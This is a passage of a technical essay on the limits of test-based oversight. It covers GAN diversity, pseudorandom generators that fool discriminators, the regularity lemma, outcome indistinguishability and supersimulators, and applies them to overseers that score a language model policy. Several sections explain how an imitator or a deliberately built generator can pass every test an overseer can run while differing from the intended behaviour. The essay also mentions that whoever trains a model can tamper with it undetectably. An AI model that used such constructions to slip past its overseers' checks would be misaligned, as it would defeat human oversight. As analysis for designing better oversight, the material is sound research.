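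Arora and Zhang also ran what they called a crude first test of the effect of discriminator size. They trained DCGANs with discriminators that varied in size by a factor of about 64 and kept the other settings fixed. The estimated support grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. This growth resembles the dependence on p in p/ε² and suggests that a more capable discriminator forces more variety.

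The resemblance is weaker evidence for the corollary than it looks. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, hundreds of times more than the 160,000 faces estimated for DCGAN, so the corollary does not guarantee that such a short list would pass. A discriminator of the same size might have detected the lack of variety if training had found the right parameters.

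### What later work found

Not every GAN had low diversity, even in 2017. *CosmoGAN* (2017) trained a GAN to produce maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It generated batches of 32,000 maps, and even the closest pairs were visibly different. The birthday argument then implies that the generator could produce far more than a billion distinct maps.

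Later researchers often used the Stacked MNIST dataset, in which each image combines three handwritten digits. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and researchers can use a classifier to count how many of them a generator produces. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists 99 for DCGAN, 940 for the later StyleGAN2 and all 1,000 for the paper's own model, R3GAN.

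They also compared two training objectives using the same small networks and the same stabilising penalties. The generator produced 693 combinations under the classic GAN objective and all 1,000 under a *relativistic* one. Under the classic objective, the discriminator judges real and generated images separately, and the generator may do well by pushing all its images just past a single boundary. The relativistic discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect gives it a boundary near every real image. So at least in this case, the same architecture could enforce more variety than it did under the usual objective.

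The outcome also varies from run to run. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (2024), a plain GAN produced about 985 of the 1,000 combinations in four runs and only 98 in a fifth, which failed to converge. The paper's own method and a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the discriminator's slope both produced all 1,000 in every run.

However, a generator that stored just one picture of each of the 1,000 combinations would get a perfect score. To measure variety in more realistic images, researchers use *recall*, which is roughly the share of real images that lie close to generated ones according to the features of a trained network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, both GANs. It lists 0.57 and 0.59 for two models that build images gradually, without a discriminator. On a smaller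 version of ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report 0.59 for R3GAN, 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. GANs have therefore closed much of the gap, but recall can miss any lack of variety that the network's fixed features don't register.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) applied the birthday test beyond images, to language models trained on artificial grammars. If 20,000 samples contain no duplicates, the model can probably produce at least on the order of 400 million different sequences. The models' outputs were very diverse.

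### When the generator is limited too

The corollary allows the generator to be anything, including a stored list. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) considers the case where the generator is known to belong to a limited class G. The discriminators then only need to distinguish the distributions in G from each other, and a small class of discriminators may be enough for that.

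They call the condition *restricted approximability*. In the main case they study, the real distribution belongs to G as well. A test class F satisfies the condition if, for all distributions μ and ν in G,

lower(W(μ, ν)) ≤ d_F(μ, ν) ≤ upper(W(μ, ν)),

up to constant factors. Here W is the Wasserstein distance, and "lower" and "upper" are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The left-hand inequality prevents a narrow distribution from passing: if the F-distance is small, the Wasserstein distance must be small too. If F also has limited capacity, the overseer can estimate the F-distance from a moderate number of samples.

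One-dimensional Gaussians are the simplest case. Let G contain the Gaussians with means between −D and D. Let F contain the single neurons max(vx + b, 0), where v is between −1 and 1 and b is between −D and D. Suppose μ has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, ν has mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, and the two differ by at most ε on every neuron in F.

The means must then be close. Any number x equals max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), so m₁ − m₂ equals the difference in the first neuron's average output minus the difference in the second's. Each of these differences is at most ε in absolute value, so |m₁ − m₂| ≤ 2ε.

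For the standard deviations, suppose μ is the wider Gaussian. We can choose a neuron that is zero up to the midpoint between the two means and rises on the side where μ has its mean. If the means were equal, this neuron would average s₁/√(2π) on μ and s₂/√(2π) on ν. Moving the means apart can only raise the first average and lower the second, so the two averages differ by at least (s₁ − s₂)/√(2π). Hence s₁ − s₂ ≤ √(2π)ε, or about 2.51ε.

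We can turn μ into ν by moving each point m₁ + s₁z to m₂ + s₂z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The average squared movement is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², which gives

W(μ, ν) ≤ √(4 + 2π) · ε ≈ 3.21ε.

An overseer that finds an F-distance of 0.01 therefore knows that the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.03. The F-distance is also never larger than the Wasserstein distance, because every neuron in F is 1-Lipschitz.

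Bai and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance in d dimensions by about 5√d · (σ_max/σ_min) times the F-distance, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest standard deviations that G allows in any direction. For example, if d = 1,000, the means have length at most 1, the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.04, and the F-distance is 0.001, then the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.32. The bound Zhang and colleagues proved for the same kind of neuron has to cover all distributions, not only Gaussians. In this example it gives about 0.99 before constants, which is almost no information.

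What the tests can guarantee depends heavily on G. The Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/1,000 in each direction belongs to this class. Some stored list of about 150 million of its samples would pass every neuron test at the same tolerance of 0.001, even though the list is more than 1.1 away from the Gaussian in Wasserstein distance. The tests are the same in both cases, so the overseer can rule out the list only because it knows that the generator produces Gaussians.

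Bai and colleagues extend the approach to mixtures of k Gaussians, which can have several separate clusters. They design the discriminators so that, for any two mixtures μ and ν in G, one of the tests is the function log μ(x) − log ν(x). The difference between its averages on μ and ν is exactly KL(μ‖ν) + KL(ν‖μ). A small F-distance therefore makes both KL divergences small, which for these mixtures forces the Wasserstein distance to be small as well. If all the component means lie within a distance D of the origin and each component has variance 1 in every direction, then

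W(μ, ν)² ≤ (D² + 1) · d_F(μ, ν).

When most of the clusters are far apart compared with the Wasserstein distance, a generator that passes has to include most of them.

The same idea works for some neural network generators, including invertible ones, in which each output comes from exactly one input. Such a network can produce a number of clusters exponential in its size, but to pass a specially designed discriminator slightly deeper than itself, a generator must still produce most of them. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. Bai and colleagues also cover generators whose outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as researchers often believe natural images do. For these, they use a modified distance that blurs both distributions with noise.

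So an overseer can get a guarantee from limits on the generator as well as from the power of its tests. To enforce a property, it does not have to test for policies that the model cannot represent, but it has to know in advance which policies those are. If its assumption about G is wrong, a stored list could pass every test again. The assumption that the real distribution belongs to G is also demanding. Bai and colleagues think that an invertible network probably cannot generate real images, because other researchers found that GAN training with such networks made the KL divergence on real data very large.

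Bai and colleagues' results also suggest another explanation for the birthday test findings. They trained ordinary small networks to reproduce a circle and a spiral in two dimensions, and the neural net distance rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance during training. They also note that a separately trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones, so the GAN had not reached a small F-distance. They conjecture that the low diversity of real GANs comes from imperfect optimisation and not from a lack of discriminating power. Huang and colleagues' jump from 693 to 1,000 combinations fits this, although it comes from small networks on a simple dataset. If the conjecture is right, the GANs that Arora and Zhang examined lacked diversity because training missed tests that their discriminators could have computed, not because of the loophole in the corollary.

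The generator needs limits even with better optimisation. Bai and colleagues point out that an unrestricted neural network can probably implement a pseudorandom function, whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from true randomness.

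## Differences that no efficient test can find

The stored lists that pass every test in F depend on a fixed limit on the discriminator's size. Cryptography gives strong reasons to think that an overseer can fail to detect that a generator differs from its target even with a discriminator somewhat larger than the generator, and even if the overseer can use any *efficient* test. A test is efficient here if its size, measured in logic gates or neurons, is at most polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or n¹⁰.

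### Pseudorandom generators

A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic function that stretches m random bits (the *seed*) into a longer string of d bits that no polynomial-size circuit can tell from d truly random bits. Any such circuit outputs 1 with almost the same probability on both, and the difference shrinks faster than 1/m, 1/m² or any other inverse polynomial as the seed gets longer.

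Yet the output is far from random. With a seed of 50 bits and an output of 200 bits, the generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A test that outputs 1 exactly when some seed produces the string would average 1 on the generator's output and at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ on random strings. The obvious way to run this test is to try every seed. A large computer could try all 2⁵⁰, but each extra bit in the seed doubles the number to try, and no computer could try 2³⁰⁰.

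A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, so cryptographers assume their existence instead.

### A small generator that passes

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to construct image-style generators. It starts from a *local* pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. The best-known candidate, which Oded Goldreich proposed, picks a few random seed positions for each output bit and combines the bits there by a fixed rule. One popular rule takes five bits, adds the first three to the product of the other two, and outputs 1 if the total is odd.

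Locality matters because it lets a network of constant size compute each output bit, with an output that changes only moderately when the input changes. In a network built from an arbitrary pseudorandom generator, the output's sensitivity to the input could grow exponentially with depth, which would make the generator more powerful than the discriminators it has to fool.

In the simplest case, the target is the uniform distribution over all strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The generator reaches at most 2^m of these 2^d strings, and any two different strings are at least 2 apart. Turning the uniform distribution into the generator's requires moving nearly all of the probability by at least 2, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 2(1 − 2^(m−d)). The actual distance can be much larger. With m = 50 and d = 200, more than 99% of all strings differ from every possible output in at least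 40 positions.

Suppose a polynomial-size ReLU network with a polynomial Lipschitz constant gave the two distributions noticeably different average scores. Then for some threshold t, the share of strings scoring above t would also differ noticeably between the two distributions. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether a string scores above t, so it could tell the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption.

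Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous targets, such as the distributions that many random networks produce from uniform noise. They require only that no distribution on 2^m points is close to the target in Wasserstein distance. Their generator combines pseudorandom bits into numbers between 0 and 1 and runs the target's network on them. If that network has constant depth, so does the generator, while the discriminators may have any polynomial depth and size.

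A discriminator can therefore be much larger and deeper than the generator and still fail. Knowing that a small network can produce the target exactly doesn't help either. Bai and colleagues got their guarantees from much more specific knowledge, for example that both distributions were Gaussian. The birthday test also fails, because a generator with a 200-bit seed could produce about 10³⁰ outputs before repeating one.

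The large Wasserstein distance follows from counting and needs no assumption. The claim that no efficient discriminator detects it assumes that there are local pseudorandom generators whose output is polynomially longer than their seed. Researchers have proved that several broad families of attack fail against Goldreich's candidate, though another kind might succeed. An unconditional proof would be hard to find. Chen and colleagues consider the claim that an explicit generator with slightly more outputs than inputs passes all constant-depth discriminators of slightly more than linear size. They show that proving even this would separate the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which was a long-standing open problem when they wrote.

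They also built a generator from Goldreich's candidate, with 50 input bits and 200 output bits, and trained four discriminators with one to four hidden layers against it. None did better than chance. This is weak evidence, because ordinary training of small networks can easily miss a test that exists.

Chen and colleagues think that natural GAN training is very unlikely to produce such a generator, but someone could build one on purpose. Other cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can tamper with it in ways that no efficient test can detect.

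Chen and colleagues suggest that a difference may not matter if no efficient test can find it, since whatever people do with the output presumably also takes polynomial time. This argument is good for pictures but weaker for oversight, because an actual overseer has far fewer tests than "all efficient tests", and whatever later acts on the output may be more capable than the overseer. Someone may also hold information that the overseer lacks, such as the seed, which lets anyone who knows it recognise the output immediately.

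### The regularity lemma

The generator above is a special construction whose success depends on an unproven assumption. The *regularity lemma*, a result in complexity theory, needs no such assumption and applies to every expert an overseer might want a model to match. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved it in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*.

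Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions and says yes to question x with probability g(x). An imitator says yes with probability h(x). For any test A, let f(x) be the score A gives to "yes" on question x minus the score it gives to "no", which is a number between −1 and 1. Then the expert's average score minus the imitator's is

E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))],

where the average is over the questions. The imitator passes if this is between −ε and ε for every test in F. The lemma shows that for any g, any F and any ε, some combination h of at most about 1/ε² tests passes. The function g may be as complex as we like, and may even consist of random answers that follow no rule.

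One of the paper's two proofs builds h step by step, in the manner of *boosting*, a technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. It keeps track of the mean squared error, E[(g − h)²]:

1. Start with h(x) = 0 for every question. The mean squared error is at most 1.
2. If some test finds a gap larger than ε, take its f, or −f if the gap is negative, so that E[f(g − h)] > ε. Replace h with h + εf.
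3. The new mean squared error is E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²]. The middle term lowers it by more than 2ε², and the last term adds at most ε², so the error falls by more than ε².
4. Wherever the new h is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1. Since g is always between 0 and 1, this can only bring h closer to g.
5. Repeat from step 2. The error cannot fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/ε² times. When it stops, no test in F finds a gap larger than ε.

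At ε = 0.1, the process takes at most 100 steps. Starting from h(x) = ½ reduces this limit to 25, because the initial error is then at most ¼. To answer a question, the imitator runs at most 100 of the overseer's tests, adds up the results with equal weights, and says yes with the resulting probability. If each test is a circuit of size s, the imitator's size is about s/ε², however much computation the expert uses.

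An imitator not much more complex than the tests can therefore pass for an expert of any complexity, so the tests cannot enforce expertise much more complex than the tests themselves. For example, suppose the questions ask whether a whole number below one million is prime, and the expert is always right. The overseer's tests use only the number's last digit and the answer. About 19.6% of the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, and the only other primes are 2 and 5. An imitator that says yes to a random 19.6% of the numbers with those endings, and no to all others, passes every test almost perfectly. But it recognises only about a fifth of the primes and is wrong about 13% of all numbers. A model that always said no would be wrong less than 8% of the time, but it would fail the tests at a tolerance of 0.01.

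Trevisan and colleagues stress that h may make many mistakes. Passing the tests guarantees only that F cannot distinguish the questions on which h is too high from those on which it is too low.

### What the tests still enforce

An overseer can enforce roughly its own level of expertise. Suppose it answers the questions with error rate e, and one of its tests checks whether an answer matches its own. The expert scores 1 − e on this test, so an imitator that passes must score at least 1 − e − ε. The imitator therefore disagrees with the overseer at most e + ε of the time. Since the overseer disagrees with the expert e of the time, the imitator's error rate is at most 2e + ε. With e = 5% and ε = 1%, this bound is 11%. Trevisan and colleagues prove a similar bound, also with a factor of two, for every approximation to g in the test class.

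The imitator cannot in general be much simpler than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any size s, there is an expert that no imitator of size s can match. For each such imitator, some test only polynomially larger than s finds a large gap between the two. An overseer therefore has an advantage if it has much more computing power than the model it judges, but not if it has less.

Requiring variety doesn't rule out such imitations either. Trevisan and colleagues apply the lemma to a distribution over n-bit strings in which no string is more than 2^k times as likely as under the uniform distribution. They obtain an imitation that obeys the same cap and that circuits of size s cannot distinguish from the original. The circuit that produces it is larger than s by a factor polynomial in 1/ε and 2^k. A short stored list of strings would pass the same tests, but it would make some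 strings more likely than the cap allows.

Real responses are rarely just yes or no. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) extends the lemma to questions with many possible answers. The imitator's size grows polynomially with the number of answers, even if the tests also receive the probability the imitator assigns to each answer. This growth is manageable for a multiple-choice exam, but not when whole paragraphs are treated as single answers, because the number of possible paragraphs grows exponentially with their length.

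### Four levels of access to a predictor

So far, the overseer has judged only questions and answers. It could also request the model's probabilities, ask the model more questions, or read its code. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied what such access adds in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Their example is a medical board that audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years.

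The program gives patient i a survival probability p(i). The board receives the patient's file with an outcome, which is either what really happened, o, or a simulated outcome, õ, which is "survived" with probability p(i). The program satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a test class F, up to ε, if every yes-or-no test A in F has

|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The four levels give the tests progressively more information about the program. The last column gives a predictor size that is guaranteed to be enough, whatever the real outcomes depend on.

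| Access | What the board can use | Predictor size that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The patient's file and an outcome | About s/ε² |
| Samples | Also the prediction for that patient | About s/ε² |
| Queries | Also predictions for q other patients of its choice | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The program itself | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the tests and d is the length of a patient's file. O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². In the last row, the size of the tests may grow polynomially with the lengths of the file and the program.

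With no access, the condition matches the regularity lemma, with real outcomes in place of the expert's answers. It ensures that predictions are right on average in every large enough group of patients that the tests can pick out, such as smokers over 60. But suppose that half of these smokers survive, and the program predicts a 90% chance of survival for half of the group and 10% for the other half, regardless of their real chances. The average is still right, but only half of the patients given 90% survive. With sample access, the board receives the predictions and can notice this, so the condition also enforces *calibration* within each group, which means that about 90% of the patients given 90% survive.

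Queries add much more to the predictor's size, because they let the board check one prediction against others. The potential argument still works, but each successful test now contains q copies of the current predictor, one for each query, so adding the test multiplies the predictor's size by about q. With only two queries per test, 100 steps could multiply the size by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the board has access to the code, the tests grow with the program, so each step can raise the size to a fixed power, and the bound becomes doubly exponential.

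Dwork and colleagues show that some of this growth is unavoidable, provided that counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe. A *clique* is a set of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. Suppose some of the predictor's cases depend on the number of three-point cliques in a network, others on the number of four-point cliques, and so on. The board can check the three-point cases directly. It can check a four-point case by breaking it into several three-point counts and getting those from the predictor, whose answers on such cases it has already tested. It then uses the four-point answers to check five-point cases, and continues upward. (The full proof also has to correct for predictors that are right on most cases but not all.)

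Each of these tests takes little compute, but a predictor that passes them all has to solve the hardest cases, which the board could not solve unaided. Weak tests can therefore force a predictor to do a difficult computation if the problem breaks down into slightly easier versions of itself and the overseer can query the predictor. The regularity lemma doesn't contradict this, because its tests check each answer without querying the predictor for others.

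Dwork and colleagues prove that queries add nothing to sample access if the board makes them all before it receives the case and keeps only a summary of fixed length. This is because a test with the right summary already written into it would do just as well. Queries help when the board can choose further ones based on the case. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that courts use, should be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions.

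Even full access to the code does not guarantee true predictions. For a fixed ε, the sizes in the table do not depend on how complicated the real outcomes are, so a predictor can pass the tests while missing any deeper pattern. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient test.

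Passing a well-chosen set of tests can still be more useful than having a low average error. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) proves that when all possible tests are allowed but none has access to the predictor, the largest gap equals the predictor's average error. A smaller test class can concentrate on the errors that matter. For example, a self-driving car that misjudges only 1% of obstructions on the road could make all its errors on parked vehicles rather than on a few leaves. A test for large obstructions would reveal this, and learning to pass a limited set of tests may take much less data than reducing every kind of error. Researchers have since used outcome indistinguishability in prover-estimator debate, in which one model estimates how likely another's claims are to be true.

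### Imitators that pass tests larger than themselves

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that an imitator can pass tests much larger than itself. For every yes-or-no function g on n-bit inputs, there is an imitator of some polynomial size s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with a tolerance of 0.1. In the regularity lemma, the imitator is larger than the tests it passes, and the counterexample with an expert whom no small imitator can match seemed to make that unavoidable.

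Both results are true because the size s and the expert are chosen in different orders. In the counterexample, s is fixed first, and then an expert is picked who is too difficult for imitators of that size. For a supersimulator, s is chosen after the expert and may depend on it, as long as s stays below a limit that is the same for all experts.

The potential argument shows why a suitable size exists. If a test of size up to s¹⁰⁰ finds a gap larger than 0.1 in an imitator of size s, adding that test to the imitator lowers its mean squared error by more than 0.01. The imitator is now much larger, so the next round uses tests up to the hundredth power of its new size. The error can fall this way at most 100 times, so at some point the imitator passes every test up to the hundredth power of its own size. Dwork and Tankala also give a different proof, which allows the tolerance to shrink as the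 imitator grows. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), they note that the result was already implicit in the 2020 work on predictors whose code the tests can read.

The limit on s in this example is n^(10³⁰⁰). A table of about 2^n entries can store any function on n-bit inputs exactly, and the limit is smaller than that table only when inputs are longer than 10³⁰⁰ bits. The process may stop far earlier for a particular expert, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

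The bound on the imitator's size is smaller when the requirements are weaker. Suppose the imitator only has to pass tests up to ten times its own size, with a tolerance of 0.25. Starting from h(x) = ½, the process takes at most four steps, each of which multiplies the size by about 11, so some imitator at most about 15,000 times the starting size will pass. An overseer with ten times the model's computing power is therefore not guaranteed to expose an imitator, at least if it accepts gaps of up to 0.25 and judges each answer on its own.

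## From generated images to a supervised policy

A GAN's generator produces whole images, whereas a language model responds to prompts that somebody else picks. The theory carries over if each test scores a prompt x together with a response y. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, such as the questions that users send, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π gives response y to prompt x. The average score of a test f is then

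E_π[f] = the average over prompts x of Σ_y π(y|x) f(x, y).

The F-distance between a policy and the reference behaviour compares these averages.

Because the policy and the reference receive the same prompts, a test that depends only on the prompt shows no difference between them. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to any other test's score doesn't change the difference it measures, because both average scores shift equally.

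### Overseers with and without reference answers

An overseer needs samples of the reference behaviour to estimate an F-distance, but many overseers have none. They only score the policy's responses, and training raises the average score.

An overseer that can read digits but can't multiply gives 408 and 418 the same mark as answers to 17 × 24, so the policy can mix the two in any proportion without changing its average mark. Suppose the overseer also sees a hundred answers to the same question by an expert. It could already check whether the middle digit was 0, but only the expert's answers give it a reason to prefer one result to the other. Reference samples let an overseer use every distinction it can test for, rather than only those it already knows how to value.

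This advantage shrinks when prompts rarely repeat. Expert answers to other multiplication questions reveal little about the middle digit of this one, and a test that works for all of them has to do something close to multiplying. Reference samples also have a drawback, because a policy that answers better than the expert fails to match the expert. An overseer that only scores answers can reward one no expert would have found, if it recognises the answer as good.

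The limits below apply to an overseer with reference samples. They also apply to an overseer that has the same tests but no samples, since it knows less.

### What matching the tests guarantees

Let h be the property that matters, written as a number from 0 to 1 for each prompt and response. For correctness, h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overseer may be unable to compute h, but perhaps its tests can approximate it. Suppose that some combination

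g = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

of a constant c and tests from F is within η of h for every prompt and response. Let W be the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. If the F-distance between the policy π and the reference ρ is at most ε, then

|E_π[h] − E_ρ[h]| ≤ Wε + 2η.

The proof is short:

1. Replacing h with g changes the average by at most η under the policy and by at most η under the reference. This accounts for 2η.
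2. The constant c adds the same amount to both averages of g, so it cancels. It still cancels if it varies from prompt to prompt.
3. The averages of each test fᵢ differ by at most ε, so its term contributes at most |wᵢ|ε. Together the terms contribute at most Wε.

When η = 0, this is the bound from the wave example. Zhang and colleagues also prove the general version for GANs. Suppose a rubric of five checks, each with weight 0.2, reproduces an expert's mark to within 0.05. Then W = 1 and η = 0.05, and a policy within 0.02 of the reference on every check has an average mark within 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 of the reference's. More samples and longer training can reduce the 0.02, but only a better rubric can reduce the 0.10.

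Larger weights often allow a closer fit, so the overseer can choose the trade-off between W and η that gives the smallest total. For example, if the best fit with total weight W has error 1/W, the smallest total is 2√(2ε). This is 0.28 when ε = 0.01 and 0.028 when ε = 0.0001, so the policy has to match the tests a hundred times more closely to make the guarantee ten times tighter.

The condition that g stays close to h on every response is hard to meet. A rubric may track quality well on answers that people write but badly on answers that only a model would write, and the guarantee needs a good fit on the policy's own answers. However, to show only that the policy is not much worse than the expert, it is enough that g doesn't overrate the policy's responses or underrate the expert's by more than η. This one-sided guarantee is not weakened if the overseer wrongly fails excellent answers of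 a kind the expert never gives.

### Imitating an expert over many steps

Abbeel and Ng used the case η = 0 to train policies from demonstrations in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A learner that matches the expert's average on every feature to within ε then earns a reward within ε of the expert's, even if it never identifies the weights.

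The method alternates between finding the feature weights under which the expert outscores every previous policy by the largest margin and using reinforcement learning to train a new policy that scores well under those weights. This resembles a GAN whose discriminator can only be a weighted sum of features. The learner copies any habit of the expert that affects the features, whether or not it is useful.

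*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the fixed features with a neural network. This network, the discriminator, scores pairs of a situation and an action, and the policy receives the scores as a reward. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) point out that GAIL in practice minimises a neural net distance, because the discriminator is a limited network. They prove a version of the guarantee above. If the true reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators, the expert's total reward exceeds the policy's by at most W times the matching error times the effective length of the task.

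If the discriminators are all constants, the distance is always zero, even if the policy is far worse than the expert. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out the same trade-off between discrimination and sample size that GANs face.

Tasks with many steps break the assumption that the policy doesn't influence its prompts. A robot's early movements determine what it faces later, and a coding agent has to work on whatever its earlier edits left behind. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, show how much then depends on where the overseer looks. In a task with T steps, they compare three arrangements, each with an average gap of ε per step:

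| What the tests compare | Largest shortfall in total reward, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| Whole runs by the policy with whole runs by the expert | εT |
| Actions in situations that the expert reached | εT² |
| Actions in situations that the policy reached, where the expert says what it would have done | εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from a mistake. It is small for a car that drifts slightly in its lane and large for one that goes over a cliff.

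The T² arises because errors can compound. Suppose T = 100 and the policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step in situations familiar to the expert. If a mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it then fails at every remaining step, it averages about five failed steps per run. Tests on the expert's situations measure only the 0.001 rate. If the overseer compares whole runs and finds a per-step failure rate within 0.001 of the expert's, the policy fails at most about 0.1 more steps per run than the expert.

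Comparing whole runs gives a better bound, but it is a harder objective to train on. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Xu and colleagues gave each method three demonstrations. Directly copying the expert's actions did worse than GAIL as the horizon grew, but it was competitive when there were many demonstrations.

### What the tests leave open

The guarantee requires h to be close to something the tests can express. A case with one prompt and n possible responses shows that an overseer needs this requirement. In this case, a policy is a list of n probabilities, and a test is a list of n scores. Suppose h is not a constant plus a weighted sum of tests.

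1. By linear algebra, there is a list v of n numbers that is perpendicular to every test and to every constant list, but not to h. Subtracting from h its projection onto the span of the tests and constants leaves such a list.
2. The entries of v add up to zero, because v is perpendicular to the constants. Start with the policy that gives every response probability 1/n. Adding a small multiple of v gives one new policy, and subtracting it gives another.
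3. Every test has the same average under both new policies, because v contributes nothing to it. The average of h differs.

The two policies have an F-distance of exactly zero, so no number of samples will let this overseer separate them.

Two policies that agree on every test can differ on h by as much as 2η*, but no more, where η* is the smallest error with which a constant plus a weighted sum of tests can approximate h. The upper bound follows from the guarantee with ε = 0. To construct a pair that reaches it, we can use the duality theorem of linear programming to choose v so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1 and its product with h is η*. The positive entries then add up to ½, and so do the absolute values of the negative ones. Doubling the positive entries gives one policy, and doubling the absolute values of the negative entries gives the other. These policies agree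 on every test, and their averages of h differ by 2η*.

Statisticians use the same identity when the tests are powers of a number (x, x², x³, …). *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves it for numbers in an interval, and *Quantum Query Lower Bounds from Classical Moment Matching* (2026) uses the doubling step for a finite set of points. Suppose jobs take between one and four hours, and the overseer cares about average speed, 1/x, but compares only average time, x. A worker who always takes two hours has an average speed of 0.5 jobs per hour. One who takes one hour for two-thirds of jobs and four hours for the rest has the same average time but an average speed of 0.75. This gap of 0.25 is the largest possible. According to a formula in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), each additional power compared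 divides the largest gap by three, so it is about 0.003 when the overseer compares the first five powers.

Adding tests does not always help so steadily, as four possible responses to 17 × 24 show. The rater in the table recognises correct answers slightly better than chance, but it also favours good formatting.

| Response | Format test | Rater's score | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 408 on its own line | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
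| 418 on its own line | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 408 inside a sentence | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 418 inside a sentence | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With only the format test, the best approximation to correctness is ½ for every response, which is off by ½, so the largest gap is 1. For example, always writing 408 on its own line gets the same format score as always writing 418 on its own line, but one is always right and the other is always wrong.

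The rater alone does no better in the worst case. A policy that always writes 418 on its own line averages 0.4, and so does one that writes 408 on its own line a third of the time and inside a sentence the rest of the time. The overseer cannot tell from the rater's average whether the answers are all wrong or all right.

Together the two tests settle the matter, because

correctness = 5 × rater's score − 1.5 × format score − 0.5

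for all four responses. So η = 0 and W = 6.5, and a policy within 0.01 of the reference on both tests has a share of correct answers within 0.065 of the reference's. The format test reveals nothing about correctness by itself, but it lets the overseer subtract the rater's bias.

These gaps are for the worst pair of policies, and some references make oversight easier. If the expert always writes 408 on its own line, its average score from the rater is 0.6, the highest possible. Every other response scores at least 0.2 less, so a policy whose average is within ε of 0.6 gives other responses at most 5ε of the time. The rater's score alone is then enough to enforce correct answers. An overseer with no reference samples could get the same result here by training the policy to maximise that score. The format test would not work for this, because a wrong answer can also get its top score.

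### A few fixed responses in place of a varied expert

The result about stored lists of images has a counterpart for policies. A *response function* is a rule that fixes one response to every prompt. An expert who might respond to a prompt in many ways is in effect choosing at random among a huge number of response functions, but an imitator can match the expert's test scores with very few of them.

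Suppose there are k tests and finitely many prompts and responses. Each response function's k average scores form a point in k-dimensional space, and the expert's scores are a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. So with 20 tests, some mixture of at most 21 response functions has exactly the expert's average on every test, even if the expert never writes the same story twice.

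For a large test class, random sampling gives a shorter list. Suppose there are M equally likely prompts. The imitator stores K responses to each, drawn independently from the expert, and picks one of the K at random whenever it receives the prompt. Each test's average is then the mean of KM independent scores. As with stored images, KM = 3,823 gives a 99% chance of passing a million tests at a tolerance of 0.05. With 4,000 equally likely prompts, one stored response to each is enough, even though the imitator then always gives the same response to the same prompt.

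The average quality survives, for any kind of quality that the tests can approximate, but the variety of responses to a single prompt may disappear. This does not matter in arithmetic, where the expert always gives the same answer. It matters somewhat more if everyone who asks for a bedtime story gets the same one. In poker it could lose the player money. An expert who bluffs a fifth of the time in every situation can have the same averages as a player who always bluffs in a fifth of situations, but an opponent can learn when the second player is bluffing. To notice the difference, the overseer has to give the same prompt twice and compare the responses.

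### Failures on rare prompts

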